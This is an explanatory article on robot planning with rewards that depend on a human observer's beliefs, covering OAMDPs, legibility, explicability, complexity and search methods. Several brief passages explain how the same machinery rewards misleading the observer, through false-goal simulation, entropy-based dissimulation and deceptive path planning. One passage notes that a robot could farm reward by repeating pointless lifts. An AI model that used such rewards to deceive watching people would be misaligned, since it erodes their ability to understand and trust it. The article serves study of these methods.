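# Robot reward functions that depend on a human observer's beliefs

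## What a reward on a human's beliefs is

In robotics and AI planning, a reward is a number that scores what a robot does at each moment. The robot's software picks actions to maximize the total. Most rewards score physical results, such as distance travelled or parts assembled. A *belief-dependent reward* also scores what somebody believes. Depending on its design, such a reward can lead a robot to make its goal obvious, hide its goal, or report what it has found.

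The smallest case has one robot and one human. The robot stands in a maze with two marked squares, A and B, and has to reach A. A woman watching from above knows that the robot is heading for one of the two squares, but not which. If the shortest path to A also leads towards B for most of its length, she will stay unsure until the two routes part. The robot could instead turn away from B at the start, which takes extra steps but lets her work out its goal sooner. A designer who prefers the second path has to include a penalty for her uncertainty in the reward, and so needs a way to calculate that uncertainty.

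### Markov decision processes

Mazes like this one come from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high to study how people guess the goal of a moving figure. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, instead planned the figure's moves with the watcher in mind. At each step the figure can stay put or move to one of eight neighbouring squares. In the psychologists' version, the penalty is 1 for a straight step or staying put and √2 for a diagonal step, so the figure never gains by waiting.

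Planners write such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The *state* s is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's square. The *action* a is one of the nine moves. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Miura and Zilberstein's robot veers left or right with probability 0.15 each, so it moves as intended with probability 0.7. The reward R(s, a) is minus the cost of the move. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

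"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The same restriction applies to the reward, so a step north from a particular square earns the same amount however the robot got there.

Most of what follows uses Q(s, a), the total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. If A is ten straight steps east of the robot, and we ignore veering and discounting, going east has a Q of −10. Staying put has a Q of −11, because the robot gets a reward of −1 and still has ten steps to go. Going west has a Q of −12.

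An MDP assumes that the robot always knows the state. Often it does not, because a sensor is noisy or a wall is in the way. The standard treatment of this harder case is by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, and its name is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations and a probability for each observation in each state. The robot now needs a *belief* b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

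b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor in front then reweights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. For example, if a robot believes a door is equally likely to be open or closed, and its sensor is right four times in five, a reading of "open" raises its belief that the door is open from 50 to 80 per cent.

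In *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for keeping a belief instead of a log of everything seen and done. The log grows without limit, while the belief holds everything in the log that matters for choosing well. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs.

### The observer model

The watching woman also has a belief, but hers is about the robot. She can see which square it occupies but not its goal. Miura and Zilberstein use *type* to mean a fixed hidden property of this kind, which might be a goal, an intention or a capability.

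The robot cannot look up her belief, so its designer supplies an *observer model*, an assumption about how she turns what she sees into probabilities. Most of the work on robots uses some version of the model that Baker and colleagues tested on people. It rests on what philosophers and psychologists call the principle of rationality: people expect an agent to pursue its goal by roughly the most efficient means. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability*, lay out the construction in steps. For each possible type, write down the reward that the observer would ascribe to a robot of that type. Solve the resulting MDP, which gives a Q value for every action in every state. Then turn those values into probabilities:

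P(a | s, type) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, type))

This is the *softmax* or Boltzmann rule, where β sets how efficient she thinks the robot is. At β = 0 she expects all nine moves equally often, and at a very high β she expects only the best one. With β = 1 and the Q values of −10, −11 and −12 above, she expects the robot to stay put about 37 per cent as often as it goes east, and to go west about 14 per cent as often as it goes east. Since β multiplies Q, its effect depends on the units of Q. Miura and Zilberstein set β to 1 in their maze and to 0.25 in a driving problem where the Q values are much further apart.

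She then applies Bayes' rule, so her new belief in each goal is proportional to her old belief times the probability of the observed move given that goal.

Miura and Zilberstein publish the numbers for one first move. From the starting square, with β = 1, the probability of going south is about 0.08 if the goal is A and about 0.05 if the goal is B. Let her start at 50 per cent for each, let her see which action the robot chose, and let the veering work the same way for both goals, so that it cancels. Then:

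P(A | south) = (0.08 × 0.5) / (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.040 / 0.065 ≈ 0.62

One step has raised her belief in A from 50 to about 62 per cent. A second step with the same 8-to-5 ratio would raise it to about 72 per cent.

Both probabilities are lower than the 11 per cent chance that a figure choosing at random among nine open moves would go south. South is a poor move for both A and B, and it counts in favour of A only because it is worse for B. The result therefore depends on which types she considers. If she also considers a third type, "moves at random", a robot that exaggerates its path to look purposeful can look broken to her. With a prior of one third on each type, the same step leaves A at about 33 per cent, B at 21 and the random type at 46.

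The 62 per cent also depends on her seeing the action itself. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze experiments, she sees only where the robot lands. A robot one square further south may have aimed there or aimed elsewhere and veered. For each goal, she has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have brought it to that square before she applies Bayes' rule.

Baker and colleagues tested how well this describes actual people. In each of their first two experiments, they showed 16 participants animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked how likely each of three marked goals was. Participants in the first experiment made these judgements as the path unfolded, while those in the second saw a longer path and judged which goal the figure had had in mind at an earlier point. A model in which the figure keeps one goal throughout correlated with people's ratings at 0.82 in the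 first experiment and 0.57 in the second. A model in which the goal may change reached 0.97 and 0.95. Even a crude rule, under which the goal is whatever the figure last moved towards, did better than the fixed-goal model, at 0.96 and 0.91.

A type that never changes gives the fixed-goal model, which is a slight problem for the robotics work because that model fails to match people's judgments in one group of mazes. In these mazes, a wall stood in the figure's way, and a gap in the wall was the quick route to B. When the figure walked round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, since a figure heading for B would have gone through the gap. The fixed-goal model's predictions match people's judgments up to this point. When the figure then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, but the model still favoured A because it takes the whole path into account.

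The gap in scores comes largely from paths with detours and changes of direction, and all the models produced similar results on most other paths. But a robot that bends its path to send a message produces the kind of path on which the models differ. The best-fitting β also ranged from 0.5 to 5 depending on the experiment and the model, so the usual value of 1 is more a convention than a measured value.

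No choice of β fixes a further mismatch. The observer in this model assumes the robot is acting as if no one were watching, which Miura and Zilberstein call the keyhole setting. Once the robot starts choosing moves for their effect on her, it no longer behaves like any of the types she considers. The error may be harmless when the robot is trying to make its goal plain, since its exaggerated moves still point her toward the right goal. A robot that tries to mislead her is in a weaker position, because an observer who suspects deception can treat its moves as evidence against the goal they suggest.

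### Adding the belief to the reward

With an observer model in hand, a designer can write the reward as R(s, a, b), where b is now the observer's belief. The simplest version for the maze charges for distance and pays for her belief in the true goal:

R(s, a, b) = −(length of the step) + w × b(A)

The weight w converts her belief into units of distance. Suppose that the step south and the return from it add 2 to the length of the path and raise her belief in A from 0.50 to 0.62, and that she learns nothing more in the ten steps that remain. The robot gains an extra 0.12w on each of those steps, so the detour increases its total reward if w is above about 1.7. With only two steps remaining, w would have to be above about 8, so a reward of this form favours telling her early.

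A reward on the observer's beliefs also violates the Markov restriction. Suppose two robots are on the same square, about to make the same move. One got there by the step south, and the observer puts A at 62 per cent. The other took a route that is equally likely under both goals, so she still puts A at 50 per cent. The rewards differ even though the state and action are the same, because her belief b depends on everything she has seen since the start. Miura and Zilberstein class such problems with decision processes whose rewards depend on history. Value iteration, the textbook method, stores one value per state, so it cannot be applied unmodified.

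The remedy is to enlarge the state. If the human updates her belief by Bayes' rule, her next belief depends only on her current belief and what she sees next, so the pair (s, b) is Markov again and the robot can plan over pairs. As Lepers and colleagues note, the full record of states and actions would also work. Either choice makes the problem much bigger. A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, and with nine possible moves per step, ten steps allow about 3.5 billion action sequences. Miura and Zilberstein call the general model, in which the observer sees everything the robot does, an *observer-aware MDP*.

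### Whose belief, and where it enters

Two other kinds of reward go by similar names, and it is easy to mistake them for this one.

The first pays a robot for its *own* belief. In an ordinary POMDP the belief already enters the calculation, but only as an average: the expected reward is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), the reward of each possible state weighted by its probability. Knowing more earns nothing unless it leads to better actions later. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, replaced that average with any function ρ(b, a) that the designer likes, and named the result a ρ-POMDP. A typical ρ measures information, using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the belief is certain:

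ρ(b) = log₂(number of states) + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

In the door example, ρ is 0 at even odds, about 0.28 after the sensor reading, and 1 when the robot is certain. Araya-López and colleagues give the example of a robot looking for a hidden object. Once it has searched every location but one, it knows where the object is without having seen it. A function of only the present state and action can't reward that knowledge, because neither indicates whether the robot has it.

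They also raise the objection that information is only a means to an end, so a well-posed problem should need no such reward. They answer that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody can say beforehand what the robot will find or what anyone should do about it. The designer must then choose an arbitrary weight for information relative to everything else. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, observe that designers usually tune this weight by hand for each task. For problems in which the agent looks first and then commits, they derive a fixed weight of 1, with information measured in natural-log units. This weight did well in most of their tests, but in one where the penalty for a wrong guess was no larger than the reward for a right one, it made the agent look more than was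 worthwhile.

A ρ-POMDP differs from an observer-aware reward in who holds the belief, whatever the belief is about. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an observer moves around to work out another agent's goal, and its reward is its confidence in the right answer. The belief is about another agent's goal, as in the maze, but the observer that holds it also collects the reward, as in a ρ-POMDP.

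A robot that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect its own belief to move in a chosen direction. Before its sensor reads the door, its belief that the door is open is equally likely to end at 80 or 20 per cent, which average to the 50 per cent it started from. It can expect to become more certain, but not more certain that the door is open. Similarly, for the woman watching the maze, by her own probabilities, the nine possible first moves average out to no change in her belief. But the robot knows its goal and picks the move, so it can push her belief in whichever direction is rewarded. If b(B) replaces b(A) in the formula above, the same planner earns its reward by misleading her.

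The two kinds also differ in how hard they are to solve. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if ρ is convex, as measures of information normally are, the value of a belief is convex too, and existing POMDP algorithms need only small changes. Lepers and colleagues point out that planning on an observer's belief lacks this structure, and the optimal value can even jump from one belief to the next.

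The other closely related case is an ordinary reward that the robot happens to earn through someone's beliefs. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes the human and robot as players in a game, where the robot's reward depends on the physical state and both players' actions. The human's beliefs are not a term in the reward, but they affect it because the human acts on them. The game in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) has this form, with a robot that knows both players' objectives and a human who knows only her own.

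A robot's reward depends directly on a human's beliefs if changing her mind can raise the reward even when her actions stay the same. If it can't, her beliefs matter only through their effect on what she does. Dragan describes a robot arm that swings wide to the right so that a person can tell early which of two bottles it is reaching for. An arm with her belief in its objective makes that detour even if she is about to leave the room, while an arm with only a task reward makes it when her knowing will speed up the task. Dragan put the belief in the objective but considered this a stopgap, because good communication should follow from solving the whole interaction well. Solving the whole interaction is far harder computationally, which is a large part of why belief-dependent rewards exist.

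Researchers still use rewards defined directly on another agent's belief. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the reward depends on the state, the action and the belief of an observer who follows the Boltzmann rule. Economics has a counterpart in psychological game theory, where a person's preferences can depend directly on what others believe, as when someone cares about their own image. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2022) survey this field in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*.

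### Who is in the dark, and about what

In the maze, the human is unsure only about the robot. She can see the walls, the marked squares and the robot's position, but not its goal. The same setup applies when she is trying to judge a robot's strength or driving style.

The observer may instead be unsure about the world. For example, a robot that has been down a corridor knows whether the door at the end is open, but a person at the entrance doesn't. The reward then depends on her belief about the door, which the robot can change by speaking or by setting off in a direction that would make sense only if the door were open. Lepers and colleagues' model allows this because the observer can be trying to infer any part of the state that she cannot see. Their robot knows the full state and exactly what she has observed.

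The robot may itself be uncertain about the world. With no human watching, this is a POMDP, or a ρ-POMDP if the designer rewards knowledge itself. With a human at a distance, both may be uncertain. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, study a robot that explores a site its human teammate cannot see and sends her facts as it goes. The planner must manage both the robot's belief and hers, and the robot must learn a fact before it can send it. A message's score is the weighted change in the entropy of her belief, so some facts count more than others.

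The human's actual state of mind is also unknown, but the observer-aware MDP does not model this uncertainty. Miura and Zilberstein's conditions for the model include that the human only watches and that the robot knows how she reasons. The b in R(s, a, b) is therefore the observer model's output, calculated without any measurement of her. If she glances at her phone while the robot steps south, the reward is still calculated as if she were 62 per cent sure.

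## A robot watched throughout in a maze, with blocks and at a crosswalk

An observer-aware MDP (OAMDP) is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩. The states S, actions A, transition function T and discount factor γ are those of an ordinary MDP, and ι is the starting state. Θ is the set of types. The observer model B is a function that takes the history (every state and action so far) and returns the observer's belief b over the types. The reward R(s, a, b) depends on this belief as well as on the state and action.

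Miura and Zilberstein let B be any function from histories to beliefs, so that the model also covers earlier methods that did not use Bayes' rule. But the number of histories grows exponentially with time, and an arbitrary B would need an entry for each. For their examples and complexity proofs, they therefore assume a Bayesian observer with a table of how likely each type is to make each move. With the table fixed, a designer can change the robot's behavior by changing R alone.

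| Conduct | What the observer is unsure of | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | The robot's goal | Minus the distance from b to certainty in the true goal |
| Explicability | Whether the robot moves at random | −b(random) |
| Simulation of a false goal | The robot's goal | b(false goal) |
| Dissimulation | The robot's goal | Entropy of b |
| Showing capability | Whether the robot can do something | b(capable) |

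Predictability does not fit this framework as well. One definition calls a path predictable if it is efficient, so the ordinary task reward already produces predictable paths. A stricter definition measures how well the observer can guess the rest of the path from its first few moves. Using it would require a separate type for every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

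### The maze

With two goals, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the observer's belief to certainty that the goal is A is √2 × (1 − b(A)), where b(A) is the probability she gives A. The distance is 0.71 when b(A) is 50 per cent, and it falls to 0.54 when the step south raises b(A) to 62 per cent. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, the robot detours south, which shows her that it isn't going to B, before it turns towards A. This reward has no term for the distance walked, but the robot still heads for A because progress towards A convinces a Boltzmann observer that A is the goal.

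For two goals, minimizing this distance is equivalent to maximizing b(A). With three goals, the two rewards differ. If she gives A and B 50 per cent each, the distance is 0.71. If she gives A 50 per cent and B and C 25 per cent each, it is 0.61, so the robot gets a higher reward when her remaining doubt is spread evenly. Miura and Zilberstein also suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Measured from certainty in A to her belief, it equals −ln b(A), which grows without limit as b(A) approaches zero. A robot with that penalty will take a long detour to avoid even one step at which she has almost ruled out its real goal.

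Early work on explicability compared the robot's plan with the plan a person expected. This comparison is hard to express as a belief over types, so Miura and Zilberstein instead adapt a Bayesian version by Sreedharan and colleagues. In that version, one type picks its moves at random, and the robot loses reward as the observer's belief in that type rises. Under this reward, the maze robot simply makes progress towards its goal.

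Legibility and explicability conflict in this maze because a move away from both goals looks random. Suppose the designer keeps the legibility reward but adds the random type to the list, so that being certain of A also means ruling out random movement. As calculated earlier, the first step south changes the observer's belief from a third on each type to about 33 per cent for A, 21 for B and 46 for random. Her distance from certainty in A rises from 0.82 to 0.84. With only two types this step brought an immediate gain, but now it brings a small loss and is worth taking only if it leads to more informative moves later. When the reward includes both legibility and explicability, Miura and Zilberstein's robot still goes south, but takes a smaller detour.

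### The blocks

The second setting is a table with four lettered blocks. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails one time in ten, and the block falls onto the table. Each action carries a penalty of 1. The robot's goal is to build a tower spelling ARMS, with the first letter at the bottom. The observer knows only that the tower will spell either ARMS or RAMS.

The most efficient plan starts by unstacking S. A robot spelling RAMS could start the same way, so this move does little to show which word the robot is spelling. The legible robot first puts R on top of A. RAMS would now take more work than ARMS, so a robot aiming for RAMS would have been unlikely to make that move.

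In a variant, R has an unusual shape and the observer doesn't know whether the robot can handle it. The types are "capable" and "incapable", and lifting R has a cost of 1 for the capable type and 3 for the incapable type. A robot that earns reward for b(capable) picks up R and puts it down again. Since both types can lift R, the observer can't infer capability from a successful lift alone. The robot's choice to lift R is evidence of capability because a robot that found R difficult would have little reason to pick it up unnecessarily.

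The robot can keep earning reward by repeatedly lifting R. Miura and Zilberstein deal with this by adding explicability, because pointless repetition makes the robot look random. As in the maze, explicability limits how much the robot will do to influence the observer's beliefs.

The entropy reward has a simpler flaw. If the observer starts at even odds, her uncertainty is already at its maximum, and a robot can keep it there by doing nothing. A legibility reward doesn't have this problem, because standing still leaves her unsure and the robot loses reward at every step while she is. An obscurity reward therefore needs a term for the task as well. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, write the combination as

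R(s, a, b) = λ × R_task(s, a) + (1 − λ) × R_belief(b)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the idle robot returns, and at λ = 1 the observer no longer matters.

### The crosswalk

In the driving problem, a car's position runs from 0 to 30 and its speed from 0 to 4. At each step it can change its speed by up to 2. A pedestrian moves forward one unit with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays still. The car loses 1 per step at a speed of 2 or 3, and 5 per step at any other speed. It loses 1,000 if it meets the pedestrian on the crosswalk. The observer doesn't know whether the car is aware of the pedestrian, and the collision penalty doesn't exist for an unaware car.

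The legible policy for an aware car is to brake immediately and keep braking until it stops. Each step below a speed of 2 earns the car 4 less reward than cruising would, and an unaware car has no reason to give up that reward. The choice of β affects how strongly braking signals awareness. With β = 0.25, the observer expects an unaware car to choose an action that earns 4 less reward about 37 per cent as often as the best action. With β = 1, the figure would be under 2 per cent, and braking once would nearly convince the observer that the car was aware.

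In another version, the observer is unsure whether the crosswalk is close to the pedestrian or far from her. It is actually far enough away that the car doesn't need to slow down. The legible policy is now to accelerate before the crosswalk, because accelerating would be inefficient if the crosswalk were close and the car probably had to stop for her later.

Miura and Zilberstein motivate the crosswalk example with a pedestrian who feels unsafe when a car approaches at high speed. But the reward covers only whether the observer's belief is correct. This reward leads to reassuring behaviour in the first version because the true type happens to be the reassuring one. A designer who cares about the pedestrian's comfort would have to add a term for it.

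### Adding messages

A driver can also wave or flash the headlights. In the 2024 paper, Miura and Zilberstein let the robot send a message alongside each move, and usually penalize it for doing so. In one maze there are five goals, labelled A to E, each either blue or green and either square or circular. The robot's path to the north-east makes B and D unlikely, but fits A, C and E equally well. The message "green" then counts against E, and "square" counts against A, which leaves C as the most likely goal.

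The observer allows for false messages. In the experiments, she assumes the robot sends a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. Each goal fits two of the four messages, so hearing "green" multiplies the odds of any green goal against any blue one by four.

The robot waits until its path has made D unlikely before it sends "green". Miura and Zilberstein explain that an earlier message would have left the observer with a high belief in A, C and D. However, the benefit of waiting is unclear. Under Bayes' rule with this message model, the order of the evidence does not affect her final belief, and sending the message earlier would have raised her belief in C at every step until the robot actually sent it.

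Messages are more clearly useful in their recycling problem, where a robot arm sorts rubbish into bins and sometimes drops an item in the wrong one. When a nappy lands in the compost, the observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot classifies nappies as compostable. The robot can resolve this by indicating which bin it is aiming for, if the penalty for sending the message is small enough.

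### The simplifications behind the model

The general tool for planning around another mind is the *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. It extends the POMDP by giving the robot a belief about the other agent too: what she has seen, how she reasons and how she chooses her actions. She may in turn have a belief about the robot, and so on down to some fixed depth. Miura and Zilberstein show that an OAMDP is what remains of an I-POMDP under five assumptions:

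1. The observer is passive. Her only action is to do nothing.
2. The robot knows what she can observe and how she reasons.
3. She sees every state and every action the robot takes.
4. The robot sees the full state as well.
5. The reward takes the form of B and R, so that it depends on what she believes about the robot's type.

Together, these assumptions remove all of the robot's uncertainty about her state of mind, because it knows her initial belief, sees whatever she sees and can calculate each of her updates. The OAMDP planner therefore needs to store only one state of mind for her, whereas an I-POMDP needs a probability distribution over the possible ones.

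Miura and Zilberstein's own examples don't fully meet two of the assumptions. In the maze, the observer sees where the robot lands but not which action it took. The robot can still work out her belief because it also sees where it landed. The crosswalk is more of a problem because the modelled pedestrian walks on at the same rate whatever the car does, while a real pedestrian may well step out sooner if she sees the car braking. Miura and Zilberstein acknowledge that their assumption isn't strictly true, but argue that it is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian and not the other way round. As a result, the car's planning leaves out any benefit from her reacting to its signal.

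The keyhole setting, in which the observer thinks the robot is unaware of her, is another simplification. In the 2024 paper's terms, a level-2 robot plans for a level-1 observer, who assumes the robot is level-0. A level-4 robot could plan for an observer who knows that robots act to influence what observers believe. B can be any function, so the OAMDP could in principle model such an observer, but the examples in both papers stop at level 2.

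### Why the planning is hard

A reward that depends on history rules out value iteration and most other standard MDP methods. Standard POMDP methods handle beliefs, but most of them store the value of a belief as the largest of several weighted sums of its probabilities, with each list of weights called an α-vector. This works in a POMDP because the immediate reward is itself a weighted sum, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). OAMDPs lack this structure because the distance from a belief to certainty is not a weighted sum of the belief's probabilities.

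Even a linear reward such as b(A) doesn't restore the structure. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the observation. In a POMDP, the planner also weights each possible observation by that probability, so the two cancel and the result stays linear. In an OAMDP, the observer divides by the probability she gave to the move, but the planner weights the robot's next state by what the robot actually does, so the two probabilities differ and don't cancel.

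Miura and Zilberstein explain why the problem can't be modeled as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the robot's type and its moves are the observations. When the robot goes south, the only possible observation is that it went south, so a POMDP would have to give that observation probability 1. But the observer must update using a probability of 0.08 for goal A and 0.05 for goal B.

They also prove that deciding whether an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer has a policy worth at least K over H steps is PSPACE-complete, provided that R doesn't need too much memory to compute. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in that class and is as hard as anything in it.

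Solving an OAMDP is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a known PSPACE-complete problem can be turned into an OAMDP. That problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true when some of its variables carry "there exists" and others "for all". The robot goes through the variables in order and chooses true or false for each "there exists" variable, while chance sets the "for all" variables.

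The robot's state records only the latest choice, so the observer's belief stores the earlier ones. The construction gives each variable its own type. If the robot sets a variable to false, it makes a move that the matching type could never make, so the observer's belief in that type drops to zero and stays there. At the end, the reward function evaluates the formula based on which types the observer still considers possible, and returns 1 if the formula is true. The robot can guarantee an expected reward of 1 only if the formula holds for every random outcome.

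For the formula "for every x there is a y that differs from x", the robot waits for chance to set x, then sets y to the opposite value and always earns 1. For "there is a y that differs from every x", the robot has to choose y first and can expect to earn only 0.5, so the formula is false.

The robot's problem is NP-hard even when it is restricted to one fixed action per state and nothing in the world happens by chance. Miura and Zilberstein prove this using 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. The robot works through the clauses and sets each variable again wherever it appears. It could make a variable true in one clause and false in another, but the observer's belief records every setting, and the robot earns the reward only if all the settings of each variable agree.

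Both results concern the worst case. The PSPACE proof needs a separate type for every variable, so it gives little indication of how hard planning is in a maze with two goals, where the observer's belief is a single number. OAMDPs also compare well with I-POMDPs, whose running time researchers put at doubly exponential in the problem's size.

### How well search works

Miura and Zilberstein tried two general search methods on these problems. AO* builds a graph of the robot's choices and their chance outcomes, and keeps extending the most promising partial plan. It finds an optimal policy if it has a heuristic that never underestimates the reward a plan could still collect. Such heuristics are hard to find for belief rewards, so Miura and Zilberstein ran AO* without one. UCT simulates many episodes, called rollouts, from the current situation. It favours actions that have done well in earlier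 rollouts, but also tries neglected ones. When a rollout reaches a situation UCT hasn't explored, UCT estimates the remaining reward by following a *base policy*, which here was the best policy for the task with no observer.

AO* had 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, and within those limits it failed to solve the legible maze and the crosswalk with an aware or unaware car. It did better with the blocks, where it could discard much of the search space. UCT ran with 0 to 100,000 rollouts, and with 0 rollouts it follows the base policy. Miura and Zilberstein averaged its results over 10 runs.

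UCT improved on the base policy in every problem except the maze with explicability alone, where the base policy was already optimal. This makes sense because an observer who expects efficiency has the least reason to call an efficient robot random. Planning further ahead generally made the problems harder, except in the block problem that combined capability with explicability and the crosswalk problem with the close or far crosswalk, because in those the robot could change the observer's belief enough in the first few steps.

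The observer model needs optimal Q values for every state, action and type before any search starts. The reported times exclude this large computation. The scores come from the same observer model that the robot plans with, so they measure how well the search maximizes the reward. No people took part, so the experiments didn't test whether anyone would understand the robot better.

The 2024 paper speeds up planning for robots that send messages as well as move. Plain UCT has to try every combination of move and message at least once, even when the message is clearly bad. Miura and Zilberstein split each decision into a message and a move, so that once "blue" has scored badly for a robot with a green goal, the search spends less time on moves paired with it. They tested this on 60 random mazes, half with a legibility reward and half with an entropy reward, and on 30 recycling problems. Splitting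 helped most in the recycling problems and made results worse in only a few cases.

### Cheaper methods

UCT does not guarantee how good its policy will be after a fixed number of rollouts. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two algorithms with theoretical guarantees. Both replace the continuous range of beliefs with a regular grid. Grid-VI runs value iteration over the grid, while Grid-RTDP uses heuristic estimates to concentrate on promising states. When stopped early, Grid-RTDP performs comparably to the existing method, which has no guarantees.

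A grid works best when there are few types. If beliefs move in steps of 10 percentage points, two types need 11 grid points for each state of the world. Five types need 1,001, and ten need 92,378.

A more drastic saving is to stop tracking the observer's belief. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, call their version a Policy Legible MDP, or PoLMDP. It scores each action in each state by how well it fits the true goal n compared with all the possible goals m:

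r(s, a) = exp(β × Qₙ(s, a)) / Σₘ exp(β × Qₘ(s, a))

The score depends only on the current state and action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP again and standard methods can solve it.

The formula resembles a Bayesian update from a single observation, but it differs from the Boltzmann observer's update. She compares each action with the robot's other options, while the formula compares the same action across goals. Suppose a robot is 10 steps from A and 12 from B, each step costs 1, and β is 1. A step that is best for both goals scores 0.88 for A, although a Boltzmann observer would learn little or nothing from it. The robot thus earns reward for being nearer to A than to B, as well as for moves that reveal its goal. It also earns as much for a revealing move when the observer is already certain as when she has no idea, whereas an OAMDP robot can gain little more once she is sure.

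Faria and colleagues compared their method, PoLMDP, with the legible MDP of Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein (2021), a forerunner of the OAMDP that tracks the observer's belief but covers only legibility. The mazes had between 40 and 5,625 squares and between 3 and 10 goals. For each maze, they drew 250 pairs of a starting square and a goal, and gave each method up to two hours per pair. PoLMDP always finished. The legible MDP failed on 40 to 60 per cent of pairs in most mazes, and on 4 to 13 per cent in those with 100 squares or fewer.

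Faria and colleagues compared the quality of the paths on 100 pairs per maze, after discarding the slowest runs. As the number of goals varied, each method did better on its own measure of legibility, but not significantly. Because the belief-tracking method had failed on so many pairs, this comparison over-represents pairs that were easy for it to solve.

They also tested whether software could learn the robot's goal from examples of its behaviour. When the examples were unconnected moves from random squares, the learner identified the goal about 80 per cent of the time after 5 PoLMDP examples or 7 examples of efficient behaviour. When the examples formed a continuous path, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of behaviour. That pattern fits the reward, which treats every move as if it were the only one the observer will see.

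Finally, 150 people each watched 10 videos of a robot moving through a maze with six coloured areas, and stopped each video when they thought they knew where it was going. Those who saw a PoLMDP robot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those who saw a robot taking an efficient route. They were also slightly more confident (6.08 against 5.78 on a seven-point scale). They answered faster on average (15.67 seconds against 18.22), but Faria and colleagues counted a wrong answer as the full length of the video, so part of that gap reflects accuracy rather than speed. None of the participants saw a robot that tracked the observer's belief, so the study doesn't show whether people would have understood such a robot better.

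## A robot seen only in some places

So far, the woman above the maze has been able to see all of it. If she had only a camera on one corridor, she would see the robot now and then, and would have to work out where it was as well as where it was going. Lepers and colleagues extend the observer-aware MDP to this case and call the result a *partially observable OAMDP*, or PO-OAMDP. Only the human's view is partial; the robot still knows the full state and what she has observed, so it can calculate her belief at every step.

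This assumption is reasonable when each square is either always visible or never visible, because the robot can then determine from its own position whether the observer sees it. If the camera sometimes misses the robot, the robot needs another way to detect when that happens.

### The model

A PO-OAMDP has twelve components. Six of them, including the set of *terminal states* in which the task is over, make up an MDP without a reward. Two more describe the human's view: a set of observations, which can include "nothing seen", and a function that gives the probability of each observation after an action and the state it leads to. An observer model turns the human's observations so far into a belief over states.

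The *target variable* is what she is trying to infer, and a function φ(s, a, s′) gives its value for each transition. The last component is the reward, which can depend on the state, the action, the next state, and her belief about the target before and after the transition.

The target variable replaces the OAMDP's type. Unlike a type, it can change at every step, so it could be a goal that switches midway, the robot's next move or the state of a door. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2024) point out in *Un cadre pour la planification consciente d’un observateur sous observabilité partielle*, an earlier French version of the work, that the variable is a convenience. A designer could write the same reward directly on the observer's belief over states.

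Any OAMDP with a Bayesian observer of the Boltzmann kind can be rewritten as a PO-OAMDP. The type becomes a hidden part of the state, and the observer sees everything else. The proof needs one extra type for the actual robot, which plans with the observer in mind. She always assigns this type zero probability. Lepers and colleagues defend leaving it out of her reasoning by arguing that an observer who expected help would create a chicken-and-egg problem, with each side trying to model the other. The PO-OAMDP is no harder than the OAMDP in the worst case, since both are PSPACE-complete.

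### How the observer updates her belief

The observer again expects the robot to follow a softmax policy π(a | s), where the state s now includes the robot's goal. After each observation o, her new belief is:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₐ P(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) π(a | s) b(s)

The human observer doesn't see the robot's action, so she averages over the actions she would expect in each state. Statisticians call this *filtering* in a hidden Markov model.

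For example, suppose the robot is at a fork, out of the observer's sight, and she gives goals A and B 50 per cent each. She expects the robot to turn left with probability 0.8 if it is heading for A and 0.2 if it is heading for B. Her camera shows the square on the left but not the one on the right. If the robot appears on the left, her belief in A rises to 80 per cent. If nothing appears, she can conclude that the robot went right, and her belief in A falls to 20 per cent, so an empty camera picture is as informative here as a sighting.

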